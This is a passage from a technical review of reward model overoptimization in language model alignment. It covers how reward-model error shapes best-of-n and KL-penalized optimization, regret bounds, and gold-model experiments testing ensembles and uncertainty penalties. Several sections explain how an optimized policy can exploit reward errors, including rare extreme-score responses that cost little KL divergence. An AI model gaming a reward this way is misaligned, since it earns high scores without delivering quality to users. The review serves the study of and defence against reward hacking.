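| Gaussian | Errors are independent of true reward | Approaches the maximum | Keeps improving |
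| Laplace | Errors are independent of true reward | Levels off between the mean and the maximum | Improves, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student-t or log-normal | Errors are independent of true reward | Returns to the overall mean | Loses its earlier gains |
| Gaussian, largest on bad responses | The error variance is greatest at one low level of true reward | Approaches that low level | Ends up worse than random |

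An extremely high score can come from a very good response or from a very large error. If errors are Gaussian, their probability falls so steeply with size that high quality is the more likely explanation.

If errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, each extra point of error is e^(1/b) times less likely, however large the error already is. Suppose half of all responses are correct, a correct response is worth one point, and b = 1. A very high score then multiplies the odds that a response is correct by e, about 2.7, so best-of-n cannot exceed 73% correct for any n.

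With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues calculate where true reward peaks when half of the responses are correct and the errors follow a Student-t distribution. The peak is at n = 11 with three degrees of freedom and at n = 22 to 24 with five, and tripling the size of the errors barely changes it. With 30 degrees of freedom, their simulations showed no decline up to n = 512, although in theory true reward must eventually fall.

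A higher correlation between score and true reward delays this kind of failure but doesn't prevent it. In a simulation with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true reward from n = 12 to n = 32, and shrank the drop from the peak to n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. Even if only a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, the true reward of the best-of-n sample eventually falls back to the mean as n grows.

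The case where errors are largest on bad responses is more worrying because it doesn't require heavy tails. Suppose half of the responses are good and half are bad. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for good responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for bad ones. A response with a score of 1 has a 69% chance of being good, but the chance falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5. The reward model still ranks a good response above a bad one 67% of the time. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, four of the six conditions of this type showed a clear decline by n = 512, including one with a rank accuracy of 83%.

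This case is also the most promising one for uncertainty estimates. An accurate estimate of the error's standard deviation would be higher for the bad responses, so subtracting it as a penalty would lower their ranking. In the other three cases, the errors have the same distribution for every response, so the estimate would also be the same and subtracting it would not change the ranking. To help in those cases, an estimate would have to indicate which responses had received a large error. Ensemble disagreement might do that for errors that differ between members, but not for errors the members share.

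Unlabeled scores can't show which case applies. When responses are either correct or incorrect, this depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect responses among the highest-scoring ones, and the same overall score distribution is consistent with many different ratios. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts its selection rule to the shape of the score distribution, which has the advantage of requiring no labels. It also uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean a distribution with many responses near the maximum score.

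### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can't reliably prevent reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget, and its true reward may be no higher than the starting policy's.

The optimized policy behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^(−3) under the starting policy. Raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 to 1% increases the average score by about 15 points and adds 0.15 nats to the KL penalty. Raising the frequency of scores above 1,000,000 to just 0.001% gives the same gain but adds only 0.0003 nats. This happens because the penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more often the rare responses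 appear, and with heavy tails their scores grow faster than that logarithm.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true reward might still improve. They consider failure more likely if the developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence at a target value.

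Bounding the score prevents this particular failure. A sigmoid, for example, would remove the extreme values from heavy-tailed scores without changing their ranking. This could make a large difference in reinforcement learning but none under best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Kwa and colleagues caution that a bounded score can misrepresent the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as with financial returns.

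They also prove that if the errors are, for example, Gaussian and independent of true reward, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward, provided true reward has no upper limit. This result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, true reward is normally distributed and the score is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of the mean, where it has Gaussian noise that averages zero. The score is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, but extreme scores come almost entirely from noise on these middling responses. Selecting responses with ever higher scores therefore brings their average true reward back to the overall mean. Errors that are largest on bad responses cause essentially the same problem.

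Their measurements from 2024 suggested that the tails of real reward models were light. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

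*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. Its experiments add heavy tails artificially to study them. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the overoptimization that researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that errors depend on true reward, so optimizing for high error also produces features that people dislike. If they are right, measuring how heavy the tails are would miss the main problem.

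### Average error and coverage

Fluri, Lang and colleagues state the general problem in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024): "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than a better policy would. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues calculate how large regret can be for a given average error.

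They measure error by ε², the mean squared difference between score and true reward over responses from the starting policy. The other quantity they need is coverage. If π* is the better policy used for comparison, its coverage coefficient is

C = E[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where the average runs over responses from π*. C is 1 if the two policies are identical, and it is large if the starting policy rarely produces the responses that π* favors. No selection method can guarantee a regret below about √(C · ε²)/4 on every problem, even with unlimited samples.

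Up to constants, the regret of best-of-n is at most

r_max · C · log(r_max/ε)/n + √(n · ε²),

provided that n is large enough relative to C. The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The right-hand term grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times more likely than it was under the starting policy. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on the winners, the mean squared error can also grow by a factor of n.

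In the worked example, if the score is 0.5 + 0.4u throughout, ε² is about 0.008 and the typical error is 0.09. At n = 64, the bound √(n · ε²) is 0.72. The score overstates the winner's true reward by 0.43 on average, which is within the bound but nearly five times the typical error.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for some problems with good coverage, the regret of best-of-n does grow with n and is at least about √(n · ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can't guarantee regret below about ε^(2/3), whereas the theoretical limit is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 0.05 compared with 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-n can match the limit's dependence on ε under a stronger condition, that no response is more than a fixed number of times as likely under π* as under the starting policy.

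The paper's method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability. For any policy π with coverage coefficient C(π), the reward model's average error is at most √(C(π) · ε²). Since the chi-squared divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, penalizing it directly limits how much the policy can magnify those errors.

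The optimal policy under this penalty weights a response by max{(r − λ)/β, 0}, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Above λ, the weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With evenly spread scores and β = 0.1, the top 1% of responses receives 4% of the probability, and multiplying the scores by ten raises that share to 14%. Under the KL penalty, the same change raised the share from 10% to 63%.

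With a suitable β, the method's regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), and for a fixed β the guarantee still holds as n grows. The method guards against reward errors by limiting how much more likely any response can become, so it needs no ensemble or other explicit uncertainty estimate. But choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, and ε must be measured on the starting policy's own responses, so a low error on comparisons of other models' responses is not enough.

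### What would restore a guarantee

Liu and colleagues say that one of the field's open problems is to determine when it is safe to optimize an imperfect reward model. The results above suggest several sufficient conditions, and each requires more than a good average score.

The simplest guarantee requires a limit on the largest error. If every score is within η of the true reward, the response that best-of-n returns is at most 2η worse than the best of the n responses, for any n. However, no finite set of held-out comparisons can establish that limit for all possible responses.

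Gui and colleagues prove that drawing more samples never reduces expected true reward if the errors are independent of true reward and the logarithm of their density is concave, as with Gaussian and Laplace errors. Calibration and rank accuracy do not test whether the errors are independent of true reward.

A developer can also limit the optimization. With a small n in best-of-n, a rare defect can't do much harm, and a chi-squared penalty bounds the harm in terms of the reward model's average squared error. Both approaches give up some improvement if the reward model is more accurate than the developer feared.

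If uncertainty intervals hold for all the candidates at once, the system can return the response with the highest lower bound, and its true reward is guaranteed to be at least that high. Average coverage is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the lower bound is too high for only 1% of responses, so a held-out test would measure 99% coverage. Among 64 independent responses, there is still a 47% chance that at least one has a bound that is too high, and selection favors those responses.

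The remaining option is to label high-scoring responses and check whether Q falls. Gui and colleagues propose measuring this with tail excess, which is the mean true reward of the top-scored responses minus the overall mean, and they test it on real candidate pools. The cutoff for "top" has to match the intended n. In the worked example, tail excess is −0.69 for the top 1% but +0.11 for the top eighth, where the good responses outweigh the defect. The reward model would look safe if we measured only the top eighth, but best-of-64 would do worse than random selection.

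## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Labeling optimized outputs is expensive because each new policy or reward model leads to new outputs to judge. A gold reward model can score any number of responses without further labeling, so researchers can track the simulated true reward throughout an optimization run.

### The design

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Take a large reward model and treat its score as the true reward.
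2. Generate two responses to each of many prompts and label the one with the higher gold score as better.
3. Train smaller reward models, known as proxies, on these labels.
4. Optimize a policy against a proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
5. Score the optimized responses with the gold model and compare the results with the proxy's scores.

In the original version by Gao and colleagues, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. All came from the GPT-3 family. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were held out.

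Drawing n new responses for every value of n would be slow, so these studies draw one pool of N responses per prompt and sort it by proxy score. Best-of-n selects the response ranked i-th from the bottom when a random subset of size n contains that response and n − 1 lower-ranked ones. This happens in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C counts combinations. Weighting each response's gold score by this fraction and summing gives the expected gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N.

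When n equals the pool size N, the best-of-n estimate uses only the top-ranked response to each prompt. Coste and colleagues used pools of 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so their estimate at n = 12,500 is based on 1,000 responses. Generating and scoring the pools took about 700 GPU hours.

### Proxy size and training data

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe each curve with two constants, *a* for the initial gain and *b* for the later loss. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted all the proxies, and only *b* changed. Larger proxies had a smaller *b* and so withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

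More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to it.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of early stopping. At any given KL divergence, runs with different penalties had the same gold score, though the paper warns that this may depend on the training settings.

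Gaussian errors independent of true reward could not have caused the decline in gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score them higher, but beyond some length, making an answer longer no longer makes it better.

Their formula also suggests what a developer could gain by collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during optimization. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

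k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d(a − b · log d) + b · d · log k.

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4 · b · d to the final gold score. The paper did not test this extrapolation, which must fail for large k because the formula does not hold at short distances.

Later work has reproduced the basic pattern. Coste and colleagues found it with openly available models, although they added label noise because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see within their range of n. Aouad and colleagues' 2026 experiments, with a much larger gold model, fit the same functional form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fits well when win rates judged by GPT-4 serve as the true reward. But a quadratic in d,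 the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well, so those data don't distinguish between the two formulas.

### Validation loss as a predictor

Gao and colleagues also made an early attempt to predict overoptimization from a held-out metric. They hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 for many proxies and found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

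Coste and colleagues found the opposite in a much narrower comparison of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

These results are compatible. Gao and colleagues' proxies ranged from nearly useless to fairly accurate, so validation loss should be able to separate them. Coste and colleagues' proxies had almost the same loss, so the remaining differences in robustness had to come from something else, perhaps errors on a few high-scoring responses. A developer choosing between several good reward models is closer to Coste and colleagues' situation. However, five proxies are too few to be conclusive, since even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

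Inaccuracy and poor calibration both raise validation loss, so it is also not a pure measure of uncertainty. The plot by Gao and colleagues therefore can't show whether calibration contributed.

Their labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, however small the difference, which left the proxies miscalibrated. They corrected this after the experiments by rescaling each proxy's scores to match the gold model's probabilities. They note that rescaling cannot affect best-of-n and probably would not have affected their reinforcement learning runs, since those had no KL penalty and used an optimizer insensitive to the scale of the reward. The rescaling therefore improved calibration without changing how much the policies had overoptimized.

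### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues used the same design to test ensembles. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies trained on the same data with different seeds. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

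The experiments compared three ways of combining the rewards from an ensemble of proxies, using their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three improved the final gold score compared with a single proxy, by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. When the labels were noisy, the mean still overoptimized, but the other two did not.

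A reward model's score has no natural zero, so percentage gains are harder to interpret than win rates, which give the share of prompts on which the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's response. The table shows win rates with 25% label noise, plus or minus the standard deviation across the five single proxies.

| Optimization | Proxy size | Mean | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
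|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% ± 1.4 | 61.3% ± 1.4 |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% ± 1.3 | 58.2% ± 1.0 |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% ± 1.0 | 73.8% ± 0.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% ± 3.4 | 59.0% ± 3.7 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% ± 3.5 | 63.1% ± 3.2 |

The 75% gain in gold score thus corresponds to a win rate of only 58%. Under best-of-n, most of the improvement came from averaging, which doesn't use the disagreement between proxies. The variance penalty mattered more under PPO, where it accounted for more than half of the improvement. This may be because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy produces, while PPO can move the policy toward responses on which the proxies disagree much more.

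PPO was also harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its final gold score was considerably lower. This comparison is one of the controls needed to support a claim of mitigation, and it suggests that the uncertainty penalty did more than slow the policy down.

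The results were not sensitive to the exact settings. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The benefits persisted with 35% label noise and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between proxies during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized the proxies' mean, but rose only about 20% with the variance penalty. They take this as a hint that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting individual proxies that overestimate the reward. That is plausible, but any effective variance penalty will keep the variance low, and the measurement doesn't show whether the high-variance responses were the ones the proxies overrated.

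### Studies that also measured uncertainty

Several papers from 2024 report both a property of the uncertainty estimate and the gold reward after optimization, so their results could in principle show whether the method with the better estimate also has less overoptimization.

#### Multi-head ensembles

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a single network that has three final scoring layers, or heads. The heads share the rest of the network, which saves memory and training time. The reward is the minimum of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, PPO overoptimized against a single reward model. The three heads did about as well as a full ensemble of three, and both did better than the single reward model.

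They chose three ensemble members because, they said, earlier work had found no benefit from four or five. But the paper they cite, by Coste and colleagues, found a noticeable gap between three and four.

Ahmed and colleagues also plot the multi-head model's calibration under different ways of combining its heads' probabilities, such as taking the mean or the minimum. They describe the minimum as "technically miscalibrated" because, when the model's stated confidence is high, it is right more often than that confidence implies. This is expected. If three heads put the probability of a correct choice at 70%, 80% and 90%, and the mean is well calibrated, the minimum is 10 points too low.

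They nevertheless used the minimum for PPO and suggest that its pessimism acts as regularization. They did not run PPO with the mean, so the experiment can't establish that the minimum was better. The gold scores compare kinds of reward model, not the ways of combining the heads shown in the calibration plot. If the minimum were better, that would count against using calibration to choose how to combine the heads, because the minimum is deliberately miscalibrated.

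#### Last-layer uncertainty and AdvPO

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, come closest to testing detection on optimized outputs. Their estimate needs only one reward model. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features e(x, y), and the estimate measures how well the training data cover those features:

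u(x, y) = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the responses in the training data, I is the identity matrix, and λ and b are constants. Suppose that there are two features and λ = 1, and that the training data contain 99 responses with only the first feature and three with only the second, all of unit size. The diagonal entries of M are then 100 and 4. A new response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with only the second has 0.5b.

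M doesn't depend on the labels, so a feature that is common in the training data gets a low uncertainty even if misleading labels gave it the wrong weight in the model. M also counts the two responses in each pair separately, although a comparison provides information only about the difference between them.

To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, one for dialogue and one for summaries of Reddit posts. They ran PPO without a KL penalty and recorded the proxy score, gold score and uncertainty of the generated responses every ten steps. On both tasks, last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold score widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and on summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five models instead of three didn't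 help. A Gaussian process, another method based on the last-layer features, did well on dialogue, but on summaries its uncertainty rose too early, between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy was still accurate.

This is better evidence than a held-out test could provide, because it concerns the outputs that optimization produced. But the gap and the policy's distance from the training data both grow during PPO, so an estimate that only measured training time would also correlate with the gap, even if it couldn't tell an overrated response from an accurately scored one at the same step. The ensemble and the Gaussian process both failed on the summaries, which suggests that the test isn't trivial to pass. The ensemble may have had an unfair disadvantage, however, because the gap appears to be calculated from the 7-billion-parameter proxy's score rather than the ensemble's own average.

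The paper's training method, AdvPO, uses the estimate in an unusual way. An ordinary penalty lowers the score of each response according to its own uncertainty. AdvPO instead looks for the most pessimistic plausible weights for the policy as a whole. Ignoring the KL term, it maximizes

gᵀφ − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where φ is the vector of estimated weights and g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses. If half of the policy's responses differ from the reference in one direction and half differ equally in the opposite direction, the average difference is zero and so is the penalty. An ordinary penalty would apply to both halves. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is never more pessimistic than penalizing each response's difference from its reference separately. It also depends less on detecting individual errors,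 which makes a response-level metric such as AUROC less relevant to it.

In the gold-model experiment, the gold score fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, which also kept the policy closer to its starting point. The comparison covered only these two methods, and a KL penalty might have produced part of the same benefit. AdvPO also had the advantage of good reference responses.

A second experiment, with reward models trained on human preferences, is more informative for this question. It included ordinary per-response penalties based on the last-layer estimate and on the 3-billion-parameter ensemble. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses, and human annotators decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. On summaries, where the ensemble's disagreement had failed to track the gap, the last-layer penalty won 64 of 100 comparisons against the ensemble penalty and lost 26. On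 dialogue, where the two estimates had been more alike, it won 79 of 200 and lost 62, a difference that could be due to chance.

The better uncertainty estimate therefore produced the better policy, and the difference between policies was larger on the task where the estimates had differed more. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two estimates and two tasks. The metric was computed on optimized outputs in a simulation, not on held-out comparisons. The reward models also differed in size, and the smaller ones probably gave less accurate scores as well as worse uncertainty estimates.

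AdvPO and PPO are also hard to compare because the authors chose their final policies differently. For PPO, they picked the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which may favor a policy that has already overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising, so some of its advantage may come from using the uncertainty estimate to decide when to stop. That would still be a useful application, but PPO could have used the same stopping rule.

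#### Bayesian reward models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimate uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. They train a reward model's low-rank adapter in the usual way, then approximate the distribution of plausible adapter weights by a normal distribution around the trained values. This distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit to the training data more slowly. If Σ is the covariance of the weights and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to them, the variance of the score is ∇rᵀ Σ ∇r. A response therefore has high uncertainty if its score depends strongly on weights that are poorly determined by the training data.

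The test used best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, a 70-million-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single proxy, the gold score eventually fell. Subtracting the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy's score gave better results, and the variance perhaps worked slightly better. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single proxy, and applying the Laplace method to each member improved it further.

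For the combined version, Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent. If five members each have a variance of 1, the variance of their average is then 0.2. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the correct variance would be 0.84. The formula therefore understates uncertainty most when the members make the same errors.

The paper doesn't rank the methods by any held-out uncertainty metric. It cites earlier evidence that the Laplace method improves calibration and reports that the penalty grew as n increased. The larger penalty shows that the selected responses had higher uncertainty, but not that the overrated responses were more uncertain than the other selected responses. The conclusion claims that the method works for reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

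#### Diverse LoRA ensembles

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, try to make ensemble members disagree more. Low-rank adapters attached to the same language model tend to give similar scores, so their disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. The paper's method stacks one of the two weight matrices from every adapter into a single matrix and trains the adapters to increase the ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values). For two adapters that each contribute one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. A higher ratio means more varied weights, but it does not guarantee that the members will make different errors.

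During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores. Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone is too weak for some bad responses. The penalty on a single response is proportional to log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which is negative if the policy is less likely to produce the response than it was at the start. Such a response gets a bonus, which is a worse problem if the reward model also overrates it.

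They assess the reward models' uncertainty by ECE on preference pairs, and report that the diverse ensembles quantify uncertainty effectively and that the penalty reduces overoptimization. But ECE evaluates the probabilities computed from the ensemble's average score, while the penalty uses the spread of scores around that average. Multiplying every deviation from the average by ten would make the penalty ten times larger without changing ECE. So even if ECE and gold reward ranked the methods in the same order, that would not show that the spread was a good estimate of uncertainty.

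In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, responses from a LoRA ensemble baseline lost to AdvPO's by 65.5% to 19% on dialogue and by 84% to 16% on summaries. Both margins were wider than for the ensemble of three small reward models. Zhang and colleagues developed AdvPO, the competing method, and reimplemented the LoRA ensemble themselves, although they tried two versions and reported the better one.

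#### What the four studies compare

| Study | Uncertainty measure | Measured on | Compared by uncertainty | Compared by gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Calibration plot | Preference pairs | Ways of combining three heads | Single model, full ensemble, three heads |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rise in uncertainty with the proxy-gold gap | PPO outputs | Last-layer estimate, ensembles, Gaussian process | PPO and AdvPO |
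| Yang and colleagues | Size of the penalty | Best-of-n outputs | No ranking of methods | Single model and ensemble, with and without the Laplace method |
| Zhai and colleagues | ECE | Preference pairs | Reward models | Reinforcement learning methods |

None of the first three studies ranks the same methods by both uncertainty and gold reward, so they cannot show whether the two rankings agree. Only the human-preference experiment by Zhang and colleagues compares two estimates under the same kind of training, and it has no gold reward.

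### How simulated labels differ from human ones

The gold model defines the true reward, so its biases count as correct. If it overrates long answers, a proxy that does the same has made no error, and a policy that exploits this preference appears to improve. With human labels, all the members of an ensemble can learn the same bias from the annotators, a source of shared error that the simulation leaves out. The remaining errors come largely from limited data and random noise, which ensembles are best at reducing. Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles on human preferences and found that reward hacking persisted.

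Gold and proxy models also tend to resemble each other. Gao et al. and Ahmed et al. used the same family of language models for both, and Zhang et al. mostly did too. As with Gleave and Irving's oracle, the experiments can't detect errors that both models share. Coste et al. and Yang et al. used proxies from a different family, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gao et al. warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings.

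In their question-answering experiment, Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model on human labels and used a separate 3-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Because the gold model did not produce the labels, a gap between the two models' scores may reflect the gold model's errors as well as the proxy's.

Random label flips also imitate human disagreement poorly. People disagree mostly about responses of similar quality, but Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels regardless of how far apart the responses were. The better response therefore wins 75% of the time in every pair, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 in a Bradley-Terry model. No such model can be calibrated on all of these pairs. If A beats B by 1.1 and B beats C by 1.1, A must beat C by 2.2, which implies a probability of 90% rather than 75%. ECE measured on these pairs would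 therefore partly reflect an artifact of the simulation.

The small number of methods is a more basic limitation. If a study compares only two, a useless metric has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly, and with three the chance is still one in six. For best-of-n, testing many reward models of similar accuracy would not take much compute, because researchers can reuse the same responses and gold scores and only have to rescore the responses with each new proxy.

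## Ensembles trained on human preferences and the errors their members share

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data, training 25 reward models for each task and model size. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members rewarded some of the same bad features. Comparing the members' scores cannot reveal an error they all make, however many members there are.

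### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues separated two sources of variation among reward models, the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, using T5, a Google language model design. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, with different seeds, to produce five reward models.

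The reward models covered three tasks. In TL;DR, a policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes an AI assistant's next reply. Both use human comparisons as training data. In XSum/NLI, a policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model scores whether the article supports the summary.

For each size and task, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The table gives their mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across models.

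| Reward model size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Under best-of-n, however, they often chose different responses. The next table shows how often two 770-million-parameter models chose the same one.

| n | TL;DR, same pretraining seed | TL;DR, different seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different seeds |
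|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 78% | 87% | 81% |
| 16 | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 32 | 59% | 32% | 51% | 32% |

At every size and on both tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same best-of-16 response less than half the time. Random choices would agree 6% of the time.

Several of the 16 responses may be about equally good, so different choices need not be errors. The scores are more informative. On TL;DR, best-of-64 selection with a 770-million-parameter reward model raised that model's own score by an average of 2.12 points. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, but only 1.56 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scoring models had different pretraining seeds, and the share was about the same for the larger, 3-billion-parameter models. The remaining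 1.56 points may still include errors common to all five pretraining seeds.

Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more. During training on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training progressed, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

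The paper shows that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can behave differently under optimization. Its twenty-five models would be a good sample for testing whether a held-out uncertainty metric predicts overoptimization, because their accuracy is nearly equal and could hardly confound the result. But the paper reports averages over the models and doesn't measure their calibration or error detection.

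### Averaging helped more than penalizing disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model and differ in their fine-tuning seed. The members of a pretraining ensemble each start from a different pretrained model. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, served as the evaluator.

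The table gives win rates for best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models, using n = 64 on TL;DR and n = 32 on Helpfulness. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored the selected response higher than a response from the starting policy.

| Rule | TL;DR, fine-tuning ensemble | TL;DR, pretraining ensemble | Helpfulness, fine-tuning ensemble | Helpfulness, pretraining ensemble |
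|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model had a win rate of 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness. Every ensemble did better, and the pretraining ensembles did best. But the mean, which ignores disagreement, had the highest win rate in every column. Rules that penalize disagreement had higher win rates than the mean only with smaller reward models on TL;DR. With 220 million parameters, for example, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

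Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and in some runs the evaluator's score fell. The next table gives that score on TL;DR for ensembles that use the plain mean. Each cell shows how the score changes when the KL penalty coefficient drops from 0.03 to 0.01, which allows more optimization.

| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
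|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

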